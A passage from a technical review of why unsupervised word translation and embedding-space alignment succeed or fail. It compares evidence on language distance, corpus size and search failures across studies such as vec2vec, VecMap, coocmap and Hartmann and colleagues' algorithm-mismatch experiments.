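Unsupervised dictionary induction could fail for three reasons. The two languages may produce different geometries no matter how much text we collect. The languages may share a geometry, but the texts may be too short or too different in subject for the vectors to show it. Or the vectors may match well enough, but the algorithm may miss the match, as can happen when several alignments fit almost equally well.

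Known translations help to tell these explanations apart. A dictionary already pairs the words, so fitting a map to it requires no search, and the map's precision is a rough upper limit for any unsupervised method that uses the same kind of map. If that limit is low, a better search algorithm can't help much. The table shows what to expect if only one of the explanations is true.

| Explanation | Map fitted with known translations | More text | Better algorithm |
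|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | Poor for distant pairs | Little gain once both corpora are large | No gain beyond the fitted map |
| Data | Poor for small corpora, even within one language | Large gain | No gain beyond the fitted map |
| Search | Good | Little gain | Reaches the level of the fitted map |

### How good the fitted maps are

*Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces* (Patra, Moniz and colleagues, 2019) compares maps learned with and without known translations on the same Wikipedia vectors. The unsupervised map uses the method of Conneau and colleagues. The supervised one is a linear map that maximises the CSLS scores of known word pairs. The table gives precision at 1, in per cent, for some of the language pairs.

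| Language pair | Gromov-Hausdorff distance | No translations | Known translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-French | 0.17 | 82.3 | 83.3 |
| English-Spanish | 0.20 | 81.7 | 84.1 |
| English-Russian | 0.44 | 44.0 | 57.9 |
| English-Swedish | 0.46 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| English-Greek | 0.47 | 37.9 | 47.6 |
| English-Hindi | 0.50 | 34.6 | 37.3 |
| English-Korean | 0.92 | 5.1 | 37.5 |

Korean trails French by 77.2 points without translations and by 45.8 with them. So search accounts for part of the Korean failure, but more than half of the deficit remains when no search is needed. Hindi trails French by 47.7 points without translations and by 46.0 with them, so its search problem is negligible.

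The Gromov-Hausdorff distance measures how badly two clouds of points fit in the worst place after the best possible rotation:

$$\mathrm{GH}(X,Y)=\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\max\left\{\max_x\min_y\lVert Qx-y\rVert,\ \max_y\min_x\lVert Qx-y\rVert\right\}.$$

The measure is the largest distance from any point in either cloud to the nearest point in the other. Calculating it exactly is infeasible, so Patra and colleagues used a lower bound. They linked every pair of words closer together than a distance t, gradually increased t, and recorded the values at which separate clusters merged. The mismatch between two languages' lists of values gives the bound, and computing it requires no translations.

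Across nine pairs, the correlation between this distance and precision had a magnitude of 0.87 for the unsupervised method and 0.74 for the fitted map. Patra and colleagues conclude that the spaces become less isometric as languages become more distantly related. The table supports this only loosely. Swedish, a Germanic language like English, is about as far from English by this measure as Greek is. Korean is much further from English than Hindi is, but the fitted maps do equally well on both.

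Rotations may be too rigid for such language pairs. Patra and colleagues therefore proposed a method that encourages a rotation without requiring one, and that combines known word translations with unsupervised matching. It raised the Korean score only from 37.5% to 39.9%, so the strict rotation requirement was not the main obstacle.

Perhaps no single linear map, even a flexible one, is good enough. Nakashole and Flauger (2018), in *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation*, tested this by fitting separate maps to different regions of the English space. Each region contained all words whose cosine similarity to an anchor word, such as "multivitamins" or "dinosaur", was at least 0.5. For words in the "dinosaur" region, that region's own map ranked the correct German word in its top ten 77.1% of the time. A single map fitted to all regions did so 63.2% of the time, and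 the map from the "multivitamins" region did so 14.7% of the time.

The "multivitamins" map unsurprisingly failed, since words about nutrition vary in relatively few directions and so determine only part of the map. The advantage of local maps over the common one is better evidence that the true relation is curved. But this advantage was largest around names, such as "Copenhagen" (67.4% against 38.5%) and, for Swedish, "Kristoffersen" (57.1% against 24.3%). In four of the 14 regions tested for Portuguese and Swedish, the common map was slightly better. All three languages are also fairly closely related to English, so these results can't be used to explain why distant pairs do worse.

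### How much text the vectors need

The languages least like English often have small Wikipedias, so it is hard to tell whether a low ceiling comes from the language or the corpus. In *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?*, Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard (2020) found a correlation of 0.72 between the size of a language's Wikipedia and the quality of a fitted map from English. They then varied the corpus size while holding the language fixed.

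They took samples of 10,000 to 15 million sentences from the Spanish, Arabic and Japanese Wikipedias and trained fastText vectors on each sample. They aligned these with vectors from the whole English Wikipedia, using supervised VecMap and 1,000 or 5,000 known translations. For Spanish, they prepared a new test set of 900 word pairs without names, and a native speaker checked it.

Translation scores and geometric similarity rose with the amount of text in all three languages. Results for frequent Spanish words stopped improving at one to two million sentences, while rarer words needed about ten million. Longer training also helped, and geometric similarity kept rising after translation scores had levelled off, so comparing half-trained vectors can underestimate how much two languages share.

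In the most telling test, Vulić and colleagues aligned vectors from samples of the English Wikipedia with vectors from the whole of it, so the correct translation of each word was the word itself. The score became perfect only when the samples reached one million sentences for frequent words and five million for rare ones. With less text than that, vectors can fail to match even when the language is the same, and most small languages have less in their Wikipedias.

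This shows that a shortage of text is enough to spoil the geometry, but not that it explains the whole gap between close and distant languages. To test this, Vulić and colleagues compared Spanish with Basque, whose speakers live in the same region and may write about similar subjects. They cut the two Wikipedias to the same size, then also matched their topics, then replaced every word with its dictionary form to remove most of the difference in word endings. The table gives the mean reciprocal rank for translation from English.

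| Text used for the vectors | Spanish | Basque | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Wikipedias | 0.757 | 0.466 | 0.291 |
| Samples of equal size | 0.662 | 0.411 | 0.251 |
| Equal size and matched topics | 0.663 | 0.420 | 0.243 |
| The same, with dictionary forms only | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.129 |

Vulić and colleagues attribute most of the variation between language pairs to the amount of text and the training conditions. The Basque figures don't support this, because matching the text for size and topic removed only about a sixth of the gap between Basque and Spanish. Using dictionary forms, which removes word endings, narrowed the gap much more, but only because the Spanish score fell by 0.130 while the Basque score fell by 0.016.

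The other comparisons are mixed. Galician caught up with Spanish once the texts matched, but it is a close relative of Spanish and had been only 0.068 behind. Quechua also drew nearly level with Spanish, but only because both languages had so little text (409,000 words each) that neither scored well. With matched topics, Spanish scored 0.081 and Quechua 0.060. The gap between Bengali and Tamil shrank only from 0.152 to 0.121, which left Bengali scoring about five times as high as Tamil.

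The text may also explain why Swedish looks so remote from English in the measurements of Patra and colleagues, which used Wikipedia vectors. Vulić and colleagues mention that a bot generated most articles in the Swedish Wikipedia.

Small corpora hurt unsupervised methods too. When Søgaard and colleagues cut the English and Spanish Wikipedias to 1.1 million sentences each, precision fell from 81.19% to 46.52%. A much larger corpus did not fix the failure on Finnish, but that experiment used no known translations, so the extra text may have improved the geometry while the algorithm still missed the match.

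### Different outcomes from the same vectors

Søgaard and colleagues report in a footnote that the method did not always fail for Estonian, Finnish and Greek. In about one run in ten, depending on the random seed, it did as well as it did for Turkish, around 33%. The seed does not change the word vectors, so a usable match existed in every run, and the algorithm missed it in about nine in ten.

If each run independently has a one in ten chance of success, ten runs have a 65% chance of including at least one success. One could then try to identify a successful run without a dictionary by the average similarity of its supposed translations, as Conneau and colleagues did. A near-zero score from a single run is therefore very weak evidence about the geometry.

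Using vectors with fewer dimensions also raised precision for the failed pairs, from almost nothing to 13.53% for Estonian, 15.33% for Finnish and 24.17% for Greek. Søgaard and colleagues suggest that the larger vectors fit rare peculiarities of each language. But the smaller vectors carry less information, and precision fell for the pairs that had worked before, to 50.33% for Spanish and 20.11% for Polish. Even for Estonian, Finnish and Greek, precision remained well below what the larger vectors achieve with identically spelled words as seeds.

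Patra and colleagues built a small example in which the search goes wrong. They drew points in a plane from two large clusters and several smaller ones, then made a second set by rotating and reflecting the pattern. An adversarial method always matched the large clusters, which differed in density, but half the time it chose an orientation that misplaced the small ones. On real words, the method likewise tended to choose a related word instead of the correct translation, such as the Russian for "grandmother" for "aunt", or the word for "Argentina" for "Uruguay".

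Better algorithms have removed many of the complete failures. VecMap, the self-learning method of Artetxe and colleagues, reached 32.63% for English-Finnish without any translations. On the same vectors, the best of ten maps fitted with a 5,000-word dictionary reached 32.94%. The earlier methods therefore failed on these vectors almost entirely because of their search. VecMap had to omit similarities at random for Finnish, but doing so made no difference for Italian, German or Spanish, so the Finnish search seems to have more poor solutions where it can get stuck.

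The Finnish ceiling is also less unusual on these vectors, where the best map with a dictionary reached 36.60% for Spanish, less than four points higher. The gap between Spanish and Finnish was more than 50 points in Søgaard and colleagues' experiment with identically spelled words as seeds. The two studies used different vectors and test words, and Artetxe and colleagues' Spanish text came from news while their English came from a general web crawl. The apparent difference between languages can therefore depend heavily on the choice of corpora and dictionaries.

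VecMap still fails for many other language pairs. In *A Simple and Effective Approach to Robust Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2020) traced these failures to VecMap's first guess. When they replaced that guess with a small dictionary made by people and left the self-learning unchanged, 74 to 154 word pairs were enough for VecMap to do as well as it could with any dictionary.

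They then measured how good a first guess has to be. For each language pair, they damaged the starting dictionary by varying amounts and recorded the average cosine between the proposed translations and the correct ones. Self-learning succeeded above a threshold and collapsed below it. The first guesses for Spanish, French, Italian and German were well above their thresholds. For Vietnamese, the threshold was about 0.15 and the first guess scored 0.11. For Thai, the threshold was 0.19 and the first guess scored 0.14.

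A threshold explains why precision falls from over 30% to zero with almost no results in between. It also means the language and search explanations partly overlap. VecMap makes its first guess by comparing how similar each word is to all the others, and Li and colleagues found that these similarity patterns match less closely between correct translations when the languages are distant. A moderate difference in geometry can push the first guess below the threshold, and the search then fails completely.

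Their repair runs VecMap on vectors reduced to 50 dimensions, uses the resulting translations to restart it at 100, and continues through 200 to the original 300. It also removes the direction along which the vectors vary most. That direction accounted for 96.71% of the variance in the Japanese vectors, compared with 5.64% in the Spanish ones. The average cosine between two Japanese words was 0.991, so almost every word looked similar to every other. Removing the dominant direction lowered the average to 0.033.

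The table compares precision before and after the repair with the precision of self-learning that starts from known pairs.

| Direction | VecMap | With the repair | Started from known pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 0.07 | 37.33 | 37.07 |
| Chinese to English | 0 | 35.27 | 35.20 |
| English to Japanese | 1.03 | 48.87 | 49.01 |
| Japanese to English | 32.67 | 33.08 | 33.36 |
| English to Vietnamese | 0.73 | 47.60 | 47.13 |
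| Vietnamese to English | 0.73 | 55.53 | 57.80 |
| English to Thai | 0 | 21.60 | 24.20 |
| Thai to English | 0.07 | 13.64 | 17.76 |

The repaired method comes close to its ceiling everywhere, as the search explanation predicts. But the original failures had different causes. Chinese and Japanese failed again if Li and colleagues did not remove the dominant direction, Thai failed if they skipped the stepwise increase in dimensions, and Vietnamese needed both remedies. The Japanese problem was a defect in one set of vectors that would have made them hard to match with any language.

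The ceiling remains far below the 82.40% that the same method reached from English to Spanish. Part of the difference comes from the test dictionaries. A bilingual expert examined 200 supposed errors in English-to-Chinese translation and judged 25.5% to be correct translations missing from the dictionary. Another 18.5% were close in meaning. If the 25.5% holds for the main test, the true precision for Chinese is about 53%, not 37%. A similar check might raise the Spanish figure too, so it's unclear how much the gap would narrow.

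### Matching co-occurrence counts directly

All these methods start from compressed word vectors, but the compression might lose structure that two languages' texts share. *Accessing Higher Dimensions for Unsupervised Word Translation* (Wang, 2023) therefore matched the co-occurrence counts themselves.

The method, coocmap, builds a table for each language that records how often each of 5,000 common words occurs within five words of each of the others. It takes the square root of every count, so that very frequent combinations don't dominate, and normalises the table. As in VecMap, it compares sorted rows to make a first guess at which words are translations. It then reorders the columns so that matching columns stand for a word and its supposed translation. If the guess is good, the row for "shark" should now resemble the row for its translation. Coocmap pairs the most similar rows to make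 a new dictionary, then repeats the process.

Two additions make coocmap more robust. One caps extreme values, on the reasoning that a strong association between two words matters but its exact strength does not. The other removes the 20 directions of greatest variance. The table shows how many megabytes of text per language coocmap needed to find a substantial number of translations and to exceed 50% precision, using these additions where they helped.

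| English text | Other text | First success (MB) | Over 50% (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Chinese Wikipedia | 14 | 50 |
| European Parliament | Hungarian, European Parliament | 8 | 20 |
| European Parliament | Finnish, European Parliament | 30 | 80 |
| Wikipedia | Hungarian news | 140 | 600 |
| News | Chinese Wikipedia | 800 | 800 |
| Wikipedia | Finnish or Hungarian, European Parliament | never | never |

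By contrast, VecMap with ordinary 300-dimensional fastText vectors needed about 700 MB for the two Wikipedias in the first row and failed in all the other cases. With 100 dimensions, it also began to work for the Hungarian parliamentary text, at about 50 MB. Søgaard and colleagues and Li and colleagues also got better results with smaller vectors.

Finnish grammar evidently doesn't prevent a match. But the parliamentary records are translations of the same debates, and Wang's shuffling of the sentences hid the pairing but left the content the same on both sides. When the English came from Wikipedia, matching failed for the same Finnish text in every test, with up to 300 MB of Finnish and a gigabyte of English. The difference in content was more of an obstacle than the difference in grammar. The precision figures cover only common words, so they aren't comparable with those of the earlier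 studies.

Once coocmap had enough text to work reliably, starting its search from the true dictionary barely improved its results, so the data rather than the search was the limit at that point.

The results also bear on Huh and colleagues' derivation, in which an ideal learner reproduces a table of PMI values. Wang tried a PMI table with negative values set to zero. It was more accurate than the basic square-root table when both texts came from the same kind of source, but it failed completely for English Wikipedia and Spanish news, where the square-root table could still produce a match. Which words go together seems to carry over between corpora better than the exact strength of their association. For images and captions, You and colleagues similarly found that models agreed more on neighbours than on distances.

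### When translation without examples should be possible

These experiments show where particular methods work, but not how much two languages must have in common for any method to succeed. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues address this question mathematically in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022). They had in mind whale communication, which probably shares little structure with human language and covers different subjects.

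In their framework, a translator is a function f that turns each source text into a target text. No two source texts may have the same translation, and the correct translator must be among the candidates. A prior ρ gives the plausibility of every possible target text. It could come from a language model that knows a good deal about whales and the sea. Given source texts x₁ to x_m, one chooses the translator that makes the translations most plausible overall:

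$$\hat f=\arg\min_f\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\frac{1}{\rho(f(x_i))}.$$

An English language model assigns a much higher probability to "the calf nursed from its mother" than to "the calf nursed from its father", so a translator that often produces sentences like the second is probably wrong.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove error bounds for two simplified kinds of language. In one of them, each sentence expresses a fact that links two things, such as "sharks eat salmon". The facts form a network with n things on the target side, r of which also appear on the source side. On average each thing takes part in d facts, which serves as the measure of complexity. The agreement α runs from 0, when the two networks are unrelated, to 1, when they contain the same facts about the things they share. With at least 99% probability, the share of wrong translations is at most of the order of

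$$\frac{\ln n}{d\,\alpha^{2}}+\sqrt{\frac{r\ln n}{m\,\alpha^{2}}}.$$

More source text shrinks the second term but not the first. If there are too few facts, several things may occupy equivalent places in the network, like the corners of an equilateral triangle, and they cannot be told apart however much text there is. Greater complexity can make up for a lack of agreement, but if α falls from 0.8 to 0.4, each thing must take part in four times as many facts to keep the first term the same.

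The second model does without sentence structure. It assumes only that some texts are nonsense in both languages, as "I died 3 times tomorrow" would be. If α is now the share of such nonsense, |T| the number of possible source texts and |Θ| the number of candidate translators, the error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\ln|\Theta|}{\alpha\min(m,|T|)}.$$

Choosing a translator from a small family helps because fewer wrong candidates can pass by luck. Restricting a word-vector map to rotations has a similar purpose.

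Neither result requires the two languages to have similar grammar. Both depend on how much their speakers agree about the world and how much they talk about it. This fits Wang's finding that Finnish matched English when both described the same debates. But the bounds don't apply to that experiment or to any other with word vectors, because they assume randomly generated networks or sets of texts and a method that always finds the best-scoring translator, which can be too slow to use. Goldwasser and colleagues tested them only on artificial languages, with nine things on one side and ten on the other in the network case. The bounds also require one-to-one translation, which real words don't always allow. Spanish, for example, uses "dedo" for both fingers and toes.

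### Why joint training is a different test

Multilingual models give translations similar representations, but this may not settle whether the languages, the data or the search is at fault. In *Analyzing the Limitations of Cross-lingual Word Embedding Mappings*, Ormazabal, Artetxe and colleagues (2019) compared joint and separate training on the same text, a collection of web pages with their translations. For separate training, they ran skip-gram on each language and aligned the resulting embeddings with VecMap. For joint training, they used a program to match corresponding words in each pair of translated sentences, then trained each word's embedding to predict the neighbours of both the word and its counterpart.

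| Language paired with English | Separate: precision | Joint: precision | Separate: spectral difference | Joint: spectral difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 26.3 | 65.2 | 115.9 | 28.9 |
| Spanish | 65.4 | 68.7 | 47.8 | 31.2 |
| German | 65.3 | 70.6 | 39.4 | 32.8 |
| Italian | 64.1 | 71.5 | 43.9 | 26.5 |

Joint training helped Finnish far more than the other languages. So Finnish and English words can share a space quite well, but separate training did not produce one, even though the two texts had the same content. The low precision could partly be a search failure, since VecMap received no translations. The spectral difference is harder to dismiss because measuring it involves no search. Ormazabal and colleagues mention two likely causes, the difference between the languages and the size of the Finnish collection, which had 55 million English words, compared with 492 million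 in the Spanish collection.

The joint result doesn't show that English and Finnish lead to the same geometry on their own, because the training objective pulls corresponding words together. A multilingual language model usually isn't explicitly trained to do this, but it processes all its languages with the same weights, and they can be linked by numbers, names and translated passages in the training text. Similar representations may then reflect the shared weights and links as much as any structure the languages have in common.

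Leaving out the translated text doesn't solve the problem. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) describes four models with 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and Finnish with a different proportion of translated sentences. The translations were of limited use for producing shared representations. This makes translated text a less likely explanation for the similarity, but the two languages still shared a network.

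Some methods for repairing word vectors have the same problem. According to *GRI* (2023), *IsoVec* (2022) adds terms to the skip-gram objective that control how similar in structure one language's vector space becomes to another's. This is useful for translation, but because the similarity is trained for, it is not evidence that separate learners converge.

A cleaner test is to train one model per language and compare them afterwards. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) does this with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The models shared no weights and learned from different corpora, yet their representations of translated sentences could be aligned. The main findings also held for five models from different research groups, each with about a billion parameters. A map between two models also transferred factual content from one to the other.

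Alignment improved with more data, larger models and closer languages, so the data and language explanations both still apply to modern models. Search can't explain these differences, because the comparison uses sentences whose translations are known. Separate corpora may also overlap in content, for instance through news reports of the same events, so this does not yet test unrelated sources.

Sentence representations inside a transformer may also be a better place to look for convergence between languages than word vectors. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) proposes that languages share the upper levels of a hierarchy of rules but differ in vocabulary and low-level syntax. The theory predicts that similarity between languages peaks near the middle of a network, and trained transformers show this pattern. If the theory is right, single-word vectors may be especially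 likely to mismatch, because they stay close to vocabulary and word forms, where languages differ most.

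## One language, different corpora or training objectives

Comparing two encoders for English text removes the difference between languages. If the encoders arrange texts in the same pattern, one encoder's embeddings should be convertible into the other's without any text that both have embedded. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, made such conversions with a method called vec2vec. Their results are among the best evidence that separately trained models share a recoverable geometry.

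One conjecture is that representations can be converted between networks with the same training objective and the same kind of input, even if their training data and architectures differ. Results are much weaker when the objectives differ or the texts come from different kinds of sources. Some of that decline is due to the methods rather than to differences in the geometry of the representations.

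### How vec2vec works

Suppose one encoder has turned a million texts into embeddings, and a second encoder has done the same with a million other texts. vec2vec trains small networks that carry an embedding x from the first space into an intermediate space, and from there into the second:

$$F_{12}(x)=B_2\big(T(A_1(x))\big).$$

A₁ maps the first encoder's space to the intermediate space, B₂ maps the intermediate space to the second encoder's space, and both directions share the network T. The reverse translator, F₂₁, uses A₂ in place of A₁ and B₁ in place of B₂.

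Training combines several requirements. As in the word-translation method of Conneau and colleagues, discriminators try to tell translated embeddings from real ones, and the translators change until the discriminators fail. Further discriminators do the same in the intermediate space. An embedding that enters the intermediate space and returns to its own space should come back unchanged, and so should one that makes a round trip through the other encoder's space:

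$$\mathcal L_{CC}=\mathbb E\lVert F_{21}(F_{12}(x))-x\rVert^2+\mathbb E\lVert F_{12}(F_{21}(y))-y\rVert^2 .$$

A last term is meant to keep the similarities among translated embeddings consistent with the target space.

The round trip alone doesn't identify the right translation. A translator that swapped texts about cats with texts about dogs, and swapped them back on the return, would pass this test perfectly. The discriminators would detect the error only if the two groups of texts formed clouds of different shape or density. For one pair of encoders, Jha and colleagues found that removing any one of the round-trip term, the similarity term or the intermediate discriminators reduced accuracy from 0.91 to zero.

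### Near-perfect matches on Wikipedia text

The main experiment used five encoders: GTR, GTE, E5, Stella and Granite. The two fitting samples each had a million passages from Natural Questions, a collection of user questions with answers from Wikipedia, and shared no passages. The test passages came from the same collection. Top-1 accuracy ranged from 0.82 to 1.00 across the 20 translation directions. This is the share of passages whose translated embedding is closer to the correct target than to any of 8,191 others.

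Six of those directions don't test the method, because they connect GTE, E5 and Stella, whose embeddings matched at 0.99 or better without translation. All three are built on BERT, an older language model, which presumably left them with nearly the same coordinates. The other 14 directions connect encoders with different backbones (the pretrained networks they are built on). Their untranslated embeddings matched no better than chance, while vec2vec reached between 0.82 and 1.00. It also worked between GTE and Qwen, an encoder 37 times larger, with accuracies of 0.92 and 0.88 among 1,024 candidates.

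The match is hard to find. Jha and colleagues tested standard matching algorithms on an easier task, in which both encoders had embedded the same texts, and the algorithms got almost no matches right when the encoders had different backbones. vec2vec is also unstable. Only three of 15 runs with unrelated encoders reached an accuracy of 0.80 in the time allowed, compared with 14 of 15 with related encoders. The published scores come from the best of several runs.

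The experiment varied the encoders' training distributions but did not control how much they differed. The fitting samples were separate draws from one distribution, and the test inputs came from the same distribution.

### A map that is almost a rotation

vec2vec's translators are flexible networks and could in principle bend one space to fit the other. Dar's mini-vec2vec shows that little bending is necessary. After its first rough matching, which compares clusters of sentences, it repeatedly fits a rotation to the current pairs and averages it with the current map:

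$$W\leftarrow \tfrac12 W+\tfrac12 W_{\text{new}} .$$

The average of two rotations is nearly a rotation if the two are similar. In a plane, averaging two rotations that are 10 degrees apart gives a rotation that also shrinks vectors by 0.4%.

This map reached accuracies of 0.96 to 1.00 on the same five encoders, with only about 26,000 sentences per side. A run takes less than ten minutes on a CPU, while vec2vec needs one to seven days on a GPU. From GTR to E5, one of vec2vec's worst directions, the map reached an accuracy of 0.98 compared with vec2vec's 0.84, so the lower accuracy was due to vec2vec rather than the geometries.

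High accuracy doesn't mean that the two geometries are equal. The average cosine between a translated embedding and its target was between 0.49 and 0.71, which corresponds to angles of about 61 and 45 degrees. Dar subtracts the average embedding from both spaces first, and notes that this lowers the cosines. Even so, a typical translated point lands well away from its target, and is correct only because the other 8,191 candidates are further away. The result is strong evidence of common structure, and is compatible with the view that models agree more on relations among items than on exact distances.

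The method also depends on both samples coming from the same distribution, because its first step looks for clusters, such as recurring topics, that exist in both.

### The same translators on tweets and medical records

Jha and colleagues then varied only the test inputs, applying the translators fitted on Natural Questions to 800 tweets and 8,192 patient records. Accuracy ranged from 0.53 to 1.00 on tweets and, depending on the encoders, from 0.01 to 1.00 on medical records. The table gives results for some of the translation directions, and its last column shows how well the medical embeddings matched before translation.

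| Direction | Same backbone | Natural Questions | Tweets | Medical records | Medical records, untranslated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | no | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Stella to GTR | no | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| Granite to GTE | no | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| GTR to E5 | no | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GTE to E5 | yes | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| E5 to Stella | yes | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
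| GTE to Stella | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The perfect scores on medical records were for GTE and Stella, whose embeddings need no translation. The best score between encoders with different backbones was 0.60.

GTE and E5 matched on 98% of the medical records before translation and on only 54% after it. The two encoders represented the records similarly, so the translator caused the drop. The translator is a flexible network fitted to encyclopedia passages, and its output can be almost arbitrary for inputs unlike those passages. The same comparison isn't possible for encoders with different backbones, because their embeddings never match before translation. For those encoders, a map fitted to known pairs of medical records would show how much of the loss comes from the translators.

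The medical records may also be harder to tell apart. From GTR to E5, accuracy fell from 0.84 on Natural Questions to 0.01 on the medical records, but the average cosine between translation and target only fell from 0.83 to 0.82. The translations seem to be about as close to their targets as before, but many other records are just as close. Even in this direction, the correct record ranked 1,414th out of 8,192 on average, compared with about 4,096th for guessing.

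Jha and colleagues take the results as a sign that the translations do not depend on the domain. That seems fair for tweets, but it is too strong a claim for medical records, because most translations between unrelated encoders missed their target there.

### An encoder trained on captions

CLIP's text encoder is a case the conjecture doesn't cover. It was trained to match captions with images, so its objective and training distribution both differ from those of the other encoders. But both the fitting samples and the test passages came from Natural Questions.

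| Other encoder | Into CLIP's space | Out of CLIP's space |
|---|---|---|
| Granite | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Stella | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| GTR | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| E5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GTE | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A score of 0.72 among 8,192 candidates is surprisingly high for an encoder trained so differently. Translation into CLIP's space was less accurate than translation out of it. Perhaps CLIP's embeddings omit distinctions that don't matter for pictures, such as the difference between contract law and tax law, so many passages end up close together.

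GTE probably scores zero because training failed to find a translation that exists. GTE and Stella match perfectly without translation, so one could take the Stella embedding nearest to a GTE embedding and apply the Stella translator, which is right 31% of the time. If Stella shares structure with CLIP, GTE must share much of it. vec2vec trains both directions together, so a bad run ruins both. If one run in five succeeds, as with the unrelated encoders above, five runs will all fail about a third of the time.

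The CLIP experiment can't show whether 0.35 for Granite is close to the best score that any map could achieve.

### Parliamentary, encyclopedic and medical corpora

The encoders in these experiments learned from broad collections of text. Word vectors allow a more direct test because researchers can train them on one narrow corpus. Søgaard and colleagues trained separate fastText vectors on European Parliament proceedings, Wikipedia articles and medical documents. They limited every corpus to 1.1 million sentences, the size of the smallest, and tried the unsupervised alignment method of Conneau and colleagues on every combination. The words used to fit each alignment and the words used to test it came from the same vectors.

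For English and Spanish, the method worked well whenever both corpora were of the same kind, but precision was close to zero when they were of different kinds. It did poorly on English with Finnish and English with Hungarian for every combination of corpora, and Søgaard and colleagues suggest that these languages need more text.

A change of domain can alter the geometry, as happened with "bank" in the invented corpora. "Administration" probably means giving a drug in most medical documents and a government in most parliamentary speeches, so its neighbours will differ between the two.

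But the geometries must have shared some structure. When Søgaard and colleagues used identically spelled words as a starting dictionary, they got decent results in many of the combinations where the unsupervised method had failed. As with Finnish and Greek, the search seems to fail well before the shared structure disappears. Wang's later experiments with co-occurrence counts support this, since they matched English Wikipedia with Hungarian news once there was enough text.

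Compared with the ideal control, all these combinations changed language as well as domain. Søgaard and colleagues did not run that control, which would match English parliamentary text with English medical text so that any difference came from the domain.

### Two algorithms for the same text

The second test by Søgaard and colleagues kept the data the same and changed only the training algorithm. CBOW (continuous bag of words) reverses skip-gram's task and predicts a word from its neighbours taken together. The English vectors always came from skip-gram with a context of two words on either side. The table gives precision at 1, in per cent, for English to Spanish.

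| Settings for Spanish | Skip-gram | CBOW |
|---|---|---|
| Same as for English | 81.89 | 0.00 |
| Context of ten words | 81.28 | 0.07 |
| Different letter sequences | 80.74 | 0.00 |
| Both changes | 80.15 | 0.13 |

Changing the algorithm caused complete failure, although changing the settings had little effect. The CBOW vectors themselves were sound, since their similarities agreed with human ratings of Spanish word pairs about as well as those of the skip-gram vectors did.

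In *Why is unsupervised alignment of English embeddings from different algorithms so hard?*, Hartmann, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2018) tested whether skip-gram and CBOW produce different geometries by matching English with English, so that the correct translation of each word was the word itself. They took two samples of the English Wikipedia with no text in common, each with more than 400 million words, and trained vectors with five algorithms: CBOW, GloVe, fastText, a version of skip-gram, and a direct factorisation of a PMI table.

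When both sets of vectors came from the same algorithm, the unsupervised method was right for 99.2% to 99.7% of the test words. In these tests, the training data were separate samples from a single distribution, as in the vec2vec experiment. When the algorithms differed, the method scored 0.0% for all ten pairs, even when both algorithms had learned from the same sample of text.

Hartmann and colleagues then fitted a Procrustes map to 5,000 known words for each of those ten pairs. The maps were right for 96.7% to 99.9% of the test words. So every pair has a rotation that nearly always finds the right word, but the adversarial search missed it each time. The lowest score is for skip-gram and the factorised PMI table, which is odd because Levy and Goldberg's theory relates those two most closely.

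This is the clearest example of a failed match that gives almost no evidence about whether a good map exists. It also suggests that the search depends on the overall shapes of the two clouds of points, which the adversarial method compares. These shapes vary a lot between algorithms. The average dot product between a word's vector and the mean of all vectors was 4.30 for CBOW, 0.30 for fastText and 0.0002 for GloVe. In GloVe, rare words also point away from the mean. A discriminator can use differences like these to identify which algorithm a vector came from, even though they don't affect which words are near each other.

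Centring the vectors and scaling them to the same length didn't help. During training, the discriminator quickly learned to separate the two sets, and the map never recovered. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that the search can get stuck in one of many poor solutions, but they present this as an open question. They tried only this one unsupervised method, so a search that compares similarities between words might do better.

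### How training objectives affect vision models

For word vectors, changing the objective made the search fail but left the relations among words largely intact. Vision models are trained on a wider range of objectives. Supervised models learn to name what is in a picture, self-supervised models learn from pictures alone, and image-text models learn to match pictures with captions. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) compared 64 such models on 23 image datasets, including flowers, satellite images and tissue samples.

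They were interested in whether two models that look similar on one collection also look similar on another. For each collection they computed the CKA of every pair of models, which gives 2,016 values. They then correlated the values from two collections A and B:

$$r_{AB}=\operatorname{corr}_{f,g}\Big(\mathrm{CKA}(Z_A^f,Z_A^g),\;\mathrm{CKA}(Z_B^f,Z_B^g)\Big),$$

where Z with subscript A and superscript f stands for model f's embeddings of collection A. This measures consistency and not similarity. If three pairs of models have CKAs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 on flowers and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 on satellite images, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every value has changed.

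The average correlation was 0.756. Pairs of models that are relatively similar on one collection therefore tend to be similar on others, but with many exceptions. The exceptions depended mainly on the training objective. Self-supervised models had the most consistent similarities across collections, and comparisons between image-text and supervised models had the least consistent. Architecture made little difference. Image-text models were the most similar to each other.

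The main analysis varied the test inputs and compared models with different objectives, but it did not hold the training distribution fixed. All the models trained on the largest collections were image-text models, and no image-text model had trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. A follow-up with six selected models controlled for architecture and size but could not separate the effects of objective and training data. This problem is smaller when comparing self-supervised with supervised models, because 16 of the 20 self-supervised models and 21 of the 30 supervised ones had trained on the same ImageNet pictures.

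Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a model's features to particular categories, so the features fit badly on datasets that lack those categories. They also mention that self-supervised objectives vary widely, and that the layer they used may be further from the training task in self-supervised models.

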